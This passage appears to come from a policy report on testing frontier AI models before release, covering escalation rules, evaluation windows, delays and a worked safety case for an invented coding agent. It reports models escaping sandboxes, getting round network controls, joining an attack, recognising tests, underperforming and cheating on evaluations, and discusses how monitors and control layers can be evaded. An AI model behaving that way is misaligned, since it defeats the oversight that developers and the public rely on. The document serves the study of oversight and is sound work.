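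Real use can also improve later tests. OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents it had observed and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production, but it published no figures for this effect. Verma and Tkeshelashvili reach a similar conclusion from Mythos Preview. They consider testing before release necessary, but want developers to rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use.

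A developer that learns this way exposes people to the failures it learns from. Suppose Heron fails seriously once in every 20,000 tasks. The outside pilot would then produce about 14 such failures if it ran for the full two weeks. If a monitor caught half of them, the first alarm would come, on average, after two days and one missed failure. This may be acceptable if a failure loses a tester an afternoon's work, but it isn't if a single failure could expose a hospital's records. Unlike testers, outsiders whose systems an agent might attack don't get to choose whether to take the risk.

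Some failures also develop too slowly to show up in a stage that lasts a few weeks. An agent could write insecure code that attackers discover a year later, or gradually collect permissions it doesn't need. A model might recognise that it is in a closely watched pilot and behave differently once access widens. Longer stages help reveal slow failures, but they don't make a pilot harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary use.

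Iterative deployment also requires that the developer can withdraw a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run the model without a monitor. In 2019, OpenAI could delay the next version of GPT-2 but could not recall the versions it had already published. A developer that plans to publish weights can first offer the model through its own servers. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, so the evidence has to justify unmonitored use by anyone.

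Theft of a model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints partly to secure its own development and internal use, and Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Even when a rollback is possible, it brings back the faults of the previous model. Rolling back from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5, for example, would not have stopped the sandbox exploit, because both models had used it. Developers therefore need to test the fallback model for the fault they have just found.

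### Is public release the right place for the gate?

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) drew attention to the risks of internal use. The Hugging Face attack supports this concern. A gate at public release could not have prevented it because, according to Fortune, an unreleased model played a key role. OpenAI has not named the model and has since deactivated it.

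In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) describes how this problem may grow. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some staff have discussed using future frontier models only internally, while others would stop training new ones.

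The sources are anonymous, and the report gives no test results, so it is better evidence of staff concern than of how often the models misbehave. Exame notes that neither company has announced a general halt to releases. Still, if a model that fails to launch just stays inside the company, it may remain where it has the most access.

Internal use involves fewer tasks than public use, but each failure can do more damage because the agent works inside the developer's own systems. If staff give a model one-hundredth as many tasks as the public would, and it misbehaves at the same rate per task, internal use is riskier if its average failure does more than 100 times as much damage.

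There are also good reasons to keep a gate at public release. Release adds malicious users, unexpected uses and many more tasks. Outsiders can also observe a release more easily, whereas they may never learn that a developer has given an internal agent new permissions.

The rules are beginning to cover both internal and external deployment. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the Californian and European rules in mind, applies mainly to externally deployed models. It covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

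Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes broader legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before general release. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could stop its training, internal use, or release.

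A blanket ban on internal use would also stop safety researchers from studying the model. OpenAI avoided some of this problem when it paused much of its research in August 2026 to improve security. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to new, more secure environments, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

A developer should therefore set a gate wherever a model gains users or permissions. For Heron, the most important alignment gate comes before engineers let it work on company code. Public release needs another gate, where the developer also considers misuse and the larger number of people exposed.

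### Which findings should trigger which response?

Escalation criteria work best when they offer several responses, because a developer whose only option is to cancel the launch will be reluctant to act on a small problem. During an investigation, access stays as it is while staff find out what happened. A restriction removes a tool, a permission or a group of users. A pause stops all use of the model, and a rollback replaces it with an earlier one. These could be the criteria for Heron's outside pilot:

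| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Six minor breaches in a day, such as opening files unrelated to the task | Investigate |
| Eight minor breaches in a day, or one confirmed case of getting round a permission block | Restrict the tool or permission involved |
| A second confirmed case within a week, or one that Heron tried to conceal | Pause the pilot |
| One likely attack on an outside system, or an attempt to disable the monitor | Pause all use within 30 minutes, unless staff can show that it was a false alarm |
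| A confirmed attack, or a serious fault that restrictions can't contain | Roll back to the previous model and tell the people affected |

Minor breaches need a limit on frequency because a few will happen anyway. Suppose the normal rate is one in 10,000 tasks. The testers give Heron 20,000 tasks a day, so they would see an average of two minor breaches a day. If the breaches are independent, about 21% of two-week pilots would reach a limit of six in a day at least once by chance. If the true rate doubled, about 97% of pilots would reach it.

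A limit of eight would cause a false alarm in only about 1.5% of pilots, but would catch a doubled rate only about 52% of the time. Heron's developer investigates at six, where a false alarm has minor consequences, and restricts access at eight. For an attack on an outside system, one likely case is enough, because waiting for a second would mean accepting more serious harm.

OpenAI has published a rule of this kind for its own monitoring. When the monitoring system flags concerning activity, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers the highest level of alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

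A strength of this rule is that it defaults to a pause when there is uncertainty. But up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the stop, and OpenAI's long-running model needed only an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. The requirement also covered all other tool use by Astra. The rule is designed for single incidents, so it doesn't determine how many minor failures should delay a launch.

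OpenAI also acted while it was still uncertain about Astra's capabilities. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and did not conclude that the model had reached that level until 1 September. If it had waited for firm evidence, the work could have continued under weaker security for more than three weeks. A developer could apply the same rule to alignment and restrict a model when it can't rule out that the model has a serious tendency to deceive.

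### A fixed limit, or no worse than the last model?

Developers often describe a new model's alignment by comparing it with an older one. OpenAI called Astra "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" when it released the model. A comparison is useful because both models face the same tests and graders. If a grader misses a third of the failures in each model, the ratio of their measured failure rates will still be right.

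But a standard of "no worse than the last model" depends on how good the last model was. Given Sol's 56% attack rate in the honeypot tests, a new model could have attacked in half of them and still passed. If each model's misconduct rate may be up to 10% higher than the last model's, the rate can also more than double in eight releases, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.1.

A fixed limit prevents this gradual decline and is easier for outsiders to check. However, it applies to a particular test, which will become less informative as models learn to recognise it or developers train for it. When testers switch to a harder test, the old limit no longer means the same thing, so they can run earlier models through the new test before setting a new limit.

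A fixed limit also needs a confidence level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the safeguards sections for generally not specifying a level of assurance. Suppose Heron's limit is one serious failure in 10,000 tasks, and Heron completes 10,000 tasks without one. The developer's best estimate is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound is above it, at three in 10,000. Without a stated confidence level, the developer could argue either way after seeing the result.

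A fixed limit with a stated confidence level is better for serious misconduct. Comparison with an earlier model is more useful for common, minor faults, provided the developer uses the best earlier model and not just the latest. It is unclear which approach OpenAI used for GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Who can stop a launch, and what should end a pause?

One qualified person should be able to stop a model, but restarting it should require several people to agree, because a delay is easier to undo than harm. OpenAI's rule for urgent alerts gives on-call teams this kind of role, but senior executives make the launch decisions at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

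Staff can still influence those decisions, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Mills reports that researchers and other employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. A written right to stop a launch would protect researchers when executives disagree with them.

Outside evaluators may also see problems before release. According to ITPro, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal systems, and Apollo will also study some unreleased models. The four groups will assess the models and safeguards, and reports will follow. Access and publication can put pressure on a developer, but neither gives evaluators the power to block a release.

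A pause should also have a stated condition for ending it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed each paused workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some had to meet new isolation and monitoring requirements before resuming. Staff or an outside auditor can check whether a workload meets requirements like these.

OpenAI set a vaguer condition after 20 September, when a model in training got round network controls and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders can't check how confident a company is, or how much confidence it required.

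If a serious failure pauses Heron's pilot, its developer could require five steps before access resumes:

1. Staff explain the cause, or at least identify the situations in which the failure occurs.
2. Engineers repair the model, the safeguards or both.
3. Testers replay the incident many times and try new variations of it.
4. The repaired checkpoint repeats the full set of alignment tests.
5. The pilot restarts with fewer users, and earlier clean tasks no longer count.

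The replay needs many repetitions because a model may not make the same mistake every time, which OpenAI attributes to randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the original environment. If Heron would repeat its mistake in 10% of replays, a single replay would have a 90% chance of looking clean. The developer needs 29 replays, all clean, to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. The new variations matter too, because engineers may have fixed only the exact case they saw.

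### How limits weaken under pressure

Once the repaired model is back with all 1,000 testers, Heron's developer needs another 14 clean days and a further week for late reports. A serious failure therefore delays wider access by at least three weeks, which gives the developer a reason to reclassify it as minor. The developer can reduce this temptation by writing down examples of each level of severity before the pilot begins. Reviewers outside the product team should then classify the incidents.

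Limits can also weaken through sensible adjustments. The first safeguards for OpenAI's long-running model were deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned them to interrupt users less often. Some tuning is necessary, because people start to ignore alarms that are usually false. But a change that removes false alarms can also make the monitor miss real failures. After every adjustment, the developer should rerun the same staged violations and check that the monitor still catches as many as before.

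Competition can also weaken the rules more openly. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes an exception for when rivals are careless. The Decoder notes that the exception appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Such exceptions can spread, because one company's lower standard gives the next a reason to lower its own. Anthropic also cited careless rivals when it dropped its pause pledge.

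Investors add to the pressure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic's stock market prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The post also objects that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start training its next model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. The commitment is useful, but outsiders can't tell what level of progress would satisfy the company.

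Developers could make such decisions easier to check by publishing their criteria before each stage begins. They could also keep a public log of exceptions, with the reason for each and the name of the person who approved it. Outsiders would still have to trust some of the evidence, but they could see whether a developer had changed a limit after learning the results.

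## How long should a model be tested before it is released?

Since early 2025, outside evaluators have had between three days and four weeks to test a frontier model before its release, in cases with published figures. Two standards suggest at least 20 business days (four weeks), which is enough for about one round of tests. Whether a developer should wait longer depends on what it can learn in the extra time and who uses the model in the meantime.

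### How long have outside evaluators had?

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access windows that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some of the entries, but most come with a quotation from a system card or a METR report. The table shows the main entries since 2025 and adds two later models.

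| Model and release date | Evaluator | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access to an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days of work according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release; three weeks of work |
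| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on biology only |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days of API access |

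The testing windows did not tend to lengthen as models became more capable, although the sample is small and mixes evaluators. It may also be unrepresentative, because many developers don't publish a duration. For example, METR (2026) lists the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI provided, but the list doesn't include the number of days of testing.

Evaluators also spend only part of their access period testing the model. The US government's evaluators had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, and miclchen quotes a description of that week as including "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". Evaluators need some of the time to connect their tools to the model and fix tests that don't run. They may also have to repeat some work if the developer sends a new checkpoint.

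Even a thorough evaluation has little influence on a release if the results arrive just before the launch. UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025, and Anthropic released the model on Monday 24 November. The testing lasted eight days, which left one full working day before the launch if those were calendar days and none if they were working days. METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. A developer can postpone a launch or remove a feature in six days, but it can hardly retrain and retest a model.

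Evaluators' access to information matters as much as the time they have. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credits greater access and better methods for making the evaluation more meaningful than those of earlier models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. The report adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR would probably have learned less from an extra week of testing without the reasoning or the answers.

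Most of this time was also spent testing capability rather than alignment. METR had the longest window in the table, four weeks with GPT-5, but states that it did not assess that model's alignment. It didn't assess the alignment of Claude Opus 5.5 either.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research did try to assess alignment, but its experience with Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a short testing window can prevent a full assessment. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest.

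According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on LessWrong, Apollo could not get meaningful results because the model recognised Apollo's tests too often. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments. Anthropic explains in the system card, which the post quotes, that Apollo expected this to take "a significant amount of time" and therefore decided not to give a formal assessment.

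Apollo needed time to build tests that Claude Opus 4.6 would find harder to recognise. Another week with the same tests would not have helped much. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't mention this, so discarding the runs in which it voiced suspicion would not have solved the problem. Apollo faced the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra seven months later.

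Evaluators can do more in a few days if they have built their tests in advance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of simulations that UK AISI can reuse on different models. In these simulations, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company, and the testers observe whether it sabotages safety research. They also measure whether it can tell the simulation from real deployment. If a new model recognizes the simulation, the prepared tests lose much of their value and the evaluators are in the same position as Apollo.

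Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without the alignment assessment it had sought from Apollo. The LessWrong post criticizes Anthropic for mentioning Apollo's withdrawal as little more than a procedural detail. The missing assessment would have been a reason to wait under a gate that keeps access unchanged when the evidence is unclear, though it doesn't show that the model was misaligned.

### What do the 20-day standards rest on?

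The EU's Code of Practice and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, both suggest at least 20 business days, with qualifications. In the sentences miclchen quotes, Appendix 3.4 of the Code describes the period as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", while under AEF-1 at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation of "substantially novel systems".

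Neither sentence makes 20 days a minimum for every release. "Most" and "often" allow exceptions, and a developer could argue that an updated model isn't substantially novel. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 might well have been exempt from the 20 days on those grounds, since OpenAI had released the original model almost a year earlier.

The sentences don't explain where the number comes from. It can't be a summary of METR's experience, because every METR window published before the Code was shorter. The number is best understood as a judgement about how long competent people need for one evaluation. A rough plan for Heron, the invented coding agent, shows that this is plausible:

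- seven days to connect the tests to Heron and adapt them
- five days to run them
- five days to review the transcripts
- three days to discuss the findings with the developer and write them up

This uses all 20 business days if the tests find nothing serious. Suppose reviewers find a serious fault on day 15. If engineers take five days to retrain Heron, the evaluators need 13 more days to rerun the tests, review the transcripts and write up the results. The evaluation now takes 33 business days, or more than six weeks. A second fault, found at the same point in the second round, extends it to 46 days.

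Twenty business days is a reasonable period for a first round of testing, but too short to fix problems and retest the model. It also leaves little time to test agents that work for a week at a time, because adding computers doesn't shorten an individual run.

A developer can save time by involving evaluators before training ends. Evaluators can then build and correct their tests on early checkpoints and need less time with the final one, though they still have to repeat the alignment tests on it. For example, outside testers worked with several snapshots of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, before its launch in May.

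### How much is another week of testing worth?

A developer usually learns less from each extra week of clean results than from the week before. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron has a serious fault, and that a week of testing has a 30% chance of finding the fault if it exists. The first week then has a 6% chance of finding one. If it finds nothing, the probability that the fault exists falls to about 15%, so the second week has only a 4.5% chance of finding it. If the results stay clean, the chance falls to 3.3% in the third week and 2.4% in the fourth.

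Another week of testing is worthwhile if the chance that it finds a fault, multiplied by the cost of releasing a faulty model, is greater than the cost of a week's delay. If a faulty release would cost the developer $1 billion and each week's delay costs it $40 million, the developer should keep testing while the next week has more than a 4% chance of finding a fault. If that chance drops below 4% after two weeks, the developer should stop then.

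Now suppose a faulty release would also do $4 billion of damage to other people. If we count everyone's losses from the fault but only the developer's losses from delay, testing should continue until the chance falls to 0.8%, which takes seven weeks. If users also lose $40 million for each week they go without the model, testing should last five weeks.

A developer that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to stop too early, even if its staff are honest and calculate correctly. This is a good argument for letting someone else set a minimum testing period. By the same calculation, a longer period is useless if Heron recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, because no week of testing has any chance of finding the fault.

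### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

The largest recent experiment with deliberate delay is Anthropic's. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Amodei, described several separate steps, which headlines often merged. The six-week delay applies to the training of a model that doesn't exist yet, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) attaches it to the release of Anthropic's latest model. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, is also about release.

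| Step | What Anthropic holds back | Stated reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of training for its next model, from November to January | Security of the weights and quality of alignment | After at least six weeks, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No fixed period announced |
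| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Classifiers that detect misuse are not good enough | When the classifiers improve |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve future ones | To limit how fast AI can speed up AI research | 14 days after training |

The limit on internal deployment most resembles a gate on alignment evidence, since it restricted an existing model while testers continued to study it. The release pause is about misuse, so it could delay even a perfectly honest model. Johnson quotes Amodei explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

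The pretraining delay can't produce evidence about the next model's behaviour, because there is no model to test, but it may still improve that behaviour. Anthropic is using the time to move staff to alignment and security, and Mathur reports that it is also improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current models stay available.

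Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, repeats this charge but also includes some evidence against it. It reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed in late October that the company was postponing pretraining by more than a month, and had given protection against theft of the weights as the reason. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the security explanation at the end of November. On this account, though, alignment became part of the public explanation only later.

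### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could increase it substantially (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

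Anthropic is trying this idea with a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

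Both versions restrict the model's use in AI research but not its public release. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic could sell a new model to customers on the day its training ended, unless another of its policies delayed the sale.

The waiting period could still improve the evidence about a model before that model affects later ones. A misaligned model that writes training code or grades training data could pass its faults on to its successor. At Heron's rate, a 30% chance of finding an existing fault each week, two weeks of testing would find the fault about 51% of the time and 60 days about 95%. Fourteen calendar days contain ten business days, half of what the EU Code suggests for a single evaluation. Sixty contain about 43, enough for Heron's evaluation plan and one repair, and ninety contain about 64, enough for three repairs.

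A wait has these benefits only if someone tests the model during it. A fixed wait ends on schedule even if evaluators never received access or the model failed every test. The wording of the 14-day trial also gives Anthropic considerable discretion to judge which models advance the frontier and which projects aim to improve capabilities. Some research improves both alignment and capabilities. Better training environments, for example, could make a model more honest and more skilful.

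A waiting period for each new system would slow overall AI development less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI might advance. In this model, a 60-day wait for each new system delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best system they have already deployed, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

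Gould and Bostock compare this with Amodei's hope that pacing could gain "even an extra year or two". In their model, each day of a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay. At that ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days for each system. The required wait is probably longer, because the ratio seems to fall as waits lengthen: it is lower for a 60-day wait than for a 14-day one. These figures depend on a single model of a process that nobody has observed.

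Häggström reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, and that each generation brings a 14-day wait during which no progress happens. The six waits would then delay the loss of control by 84 days. He considers this far too little and thinks a company that might be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei opposes a stop and believes it is possible to build AI safely.

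Much of this disagreement is about whether people can build such systems safely at all, which no waiting period can settle. A wait of 60 to 90 days looks useful for gathering alignment evidence, while 14 days looks short. Even a 90-day wait would probably not come close to slowing the whole field by years.

### What does a delay cost?

According to WPXI, Amodei describes six weeks as substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer has a three-month lead, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

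Anthropic's history shows that this cost can be large. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and it didn't prevent the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid. He told TIME that he suspected it was the right choice but that it was "not totally clear-cut". A company that delays its release can reduce the risk from its own model but does little to slow other companies.

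A regular testing period doesn't have to make releases less frequent, because a developer can test one model while building the next. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every ten weeks and tests each one for four weeks before release. Customers get each model four weeks later than they would without testing, but they still get a new one every ten weeks.

A minimum wait before a model is used for research can slow the pace of AI development, whereas a minimum wait before public release mostly adds a fixed lag. If each model speeds up work on its successor, holding it back delays the successor too, and these delays can accumulate over several generations. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to resist a wait before research use.

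The overlap doesn't remove the competitive disadvantage of longer testing. A company that tests for four weeks while its rival tests for one will often release three weeks later and may permanently lose some customers. If a law required the same minimum testing time of both, neither would lose ground to the other, but developers outside the law's reach would still gain on them. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a 90-day delay would take up a noticeable part of that lead.

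Investors may punish caution less than companies fear. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delays. One day's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else or expecting short delays, but it counts against the idea that announcing a safety delay always drives shareholders away.

The better a new model is than the one it replaces, the more users lose from a delay in its release. If a developer holds back a minor improvement for a month, users lose little because they can keep using the old version. They lose more when the delayed model is the first that can do some valuable task, but evaluators also know the least about such a model.

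### Delayed for the public, in use inside the company

A longer wait before public release doesn't reduce the risk from internal use, and could increase it. If a law required 90 days of testing before public release but set no limits on internal use, a company could spend those 90 days using the model to build its successor. By the time the public received the first model, the company might already have a much stronger one, leaving outsiders a generation behind in understanding what its systems could do.

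Anthropic's current rules allow something like this. It has paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improve, but it waits 14 days before using a model for research. If the release pause lasts longer than that, a model the company considers unready for the public could start helping to build future models. This is consistent, because Anthropic's staff are less likely than the public to misuse a model. But misuse classifiers have little to do with whether the model would sabotage research or exceed its authority, so a developer needs separate alignment evidence before it lets a model do that work.

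Limits on internal use, like those Anthropic placed on one frontier model, avoid part of the problem. A developer could apply the same limits to any model during validation, allowing closely monitored evaluation and safety work but not ordinary research and engineering. Safety work needs limits too, because a safety researcher may give an agent access to the same passwords and computing clusters as anyone else would.

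Giving a limited group early access can also provide evidence while the developer waits to release a model more widely. In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It planned a general release in the following weeks. OpenAI later described its preparations as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", with human red-teaming and large-scale automated tests. This could mean more tests run at the same time rather than more days of testing, so the description doesn't show how much time OpenAI had to fix any faults.

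### A fixed minimum, or until the evidence is in?

Proposals for a fixed minimum testing time before public release are much less developed than the proposal for a research wait. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that standards or regulation could set such a minimum, and the EU Code's 20 business days come closest to one. Amodei's five principles for legislation, as Parekh summarises them, would allow authorities to block a release but don't set a minimum number of days before release.

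Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow AI development in general: limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, or blocking the training and deployment of more capable models until their safeguards improve. Amodei was more enthusiastic about the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. A fixed testing period doesn't, since a careful company has to wait as long as a careless one.

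A release condition also accounts better than a fixed testing period for how long evaluators need to gather evidence. They might need ten days for a small update and three months for a new kind of agent. A fixed period of 20 business days would delay the update unnecessarily, and the agent could be released with important questions unanswered. Companies might also come to treat the minimum as the normal length of an evaluation and plan their launches for the day it ends.

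But testing "until the evidence is in" works only if someone decides honestly when that is. A developer under commercial pressure can call the evidence sufficient whenever its launch date arrives. It can also give evaluators so little time that they find nothing. Anthropic itself, as quoted by miclchen, said the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround". A fixed minimum testing period protects evaluators against this. It also lets them plan their staff and computing power, and outsiders can check compliance from two dates without access to confidential results.

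New drugs are tested for a long time before release. A drug is tried first on a small group of volunteers and then on larger groups of patients, and in the United States and the European Union a company normally can't sell it until a regulator approves it. Trials are long partly because diseases and side effects develop slowly, and more money can't speed that up. Some failures of AI agents also take time to appear, for example those that occur only late in a long session. But most AI tests are short, and a developer can run thousands of them at once.

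The comparison with drug trials fails in other ways too. A drug stays the same throughout its trials, but a model may be replaced within months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace a one-year trial would span nearly five releases. Unlike a drug, a model can also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, and it can break into the computers of people who have never used it.

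Aircraft manufacturers have to show a regulator that a new design meets detailed safety requirements before it can carry passengers, using analysis, component tests and flight tests. Certification takes as long as that evidence requires, which is a good principle for AI as well. But aircraft engineers understand the physics of their designs and have many decades of accident investigations to learn from. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and predict when it will deceive a user, so an AI regulator that copied the process would lack much of the knowledge that makes it work.

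The most defensible rule allows public release only after a model has been tested for a minimum period and has met a set condition. Heron's developer might give outside evaluators the release candidate for at least 20 business days and require their results five days before the launch decision. If a serious fault led to retraining, the evaluators would get time to repeat all the alignment tests on the new checkpoint and run any new tests the fault called for. A minor update could qualify for a shorter period if automated tests showed that the model's behaviour had hardly changed, but the evaluators, not the product team, would decide whether the update was minor. The developer would also keep Heron out of research on its successors for at least as long, so that withholding it from the public gave the developer no advantage in that research.

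## What would make the evidence sufficient, and who should judge it?

If a model can be released only after it meets a set condition, that condition must be meaningful, and someone must decide whether the model has met it. Developers and researchers increasingly want to write the condition as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### A safety case for Heron

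Buhl and colleagues (2024) described a safety case as having four parts: an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence. The objective defines "safe enough", and the scope specifies the model, safeguards, users and period that the case covers. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. A good case also lists defeaters, which are claims that would invalidate a step in the argument if they were true.

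Heron, the invented coding agent, is about to go to 1,000 outside testers, who will give it 280,000 tasks in 14 days. Its developer wants to claim that Heron will not take severe unauthorised actions in this pilot, such as attacking outside systems, stealing or destroying data, or disabling its monitor. No test can prove that, so the developer claims instead that the chance of even one such action succeeding during the pilot is below 1%. This allows about one success in 28 million tasks. Showing this directly would take about 84 million test runs with no successful severe action, so the developer splits the claim into steps.

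| Step | Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The list of severe actions is complete | Past incidents and a red team's own list | A kind of harm that nobody thought of |
| 2 | Heron attempts a severe action in fewer than 1 in 30,000 tasks | 90,000 clean runs in replays and honeypots | Heron recognises the tests, or customers' tasks differ from them |
| 3 | The monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts | 300 staged attempts, all stopped | Heron's real attempts look different from the staged ones |
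| 4 | Permissions let through fewer than 1 in 10 of the attempts that the monitor misses | 30 staged attempts without the monitor, all stopped | A flaw in the sandbox, or a customer who grants wider access |
| 5 | Steps 2 to 4 fail independently | Separate teams built the monitor and the permissions | One weakness defeats several steps at once |
| 6 | The pilot uses the version that testers examined | Records of the checkpoint and its settings | A late update |

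If every step holds, a severe action succeeds in at most 1 in 30 million tasks (1/30,000 × 1/100 × 1/10), so the chance that one succeeds during the whole pilot is at most about 0.9%.

Step 2 is the weakest step. Staff can test the monitor and the permissions by ordering Heron to misbehave, but they can't use orders to find out what it would do when it believes nobody is checking. If Heron recognised the tests and its true rate of attempting severe actions is one in 1,000 tasks, the pilot would contain about 280 attempts, with about a 24% chance that at least one succeeds.

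Step 5 is also fragile because an agent that adapts to one safeguard, as OpenAI's long-running model did, may get past the next one for the same reason. Multiplying the three rates would then give too low a figure.

Clymer and colleagues would class step 2 as a trustworthiness argument, and steps 3 and 4 as control arguments. The developer can rely more on one kind and less on the other. Halving the monitor's miss rate reduces the risk as much as halving Heron's rate of attempts, and is much easier to demonstrate.

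### What developers have written so far

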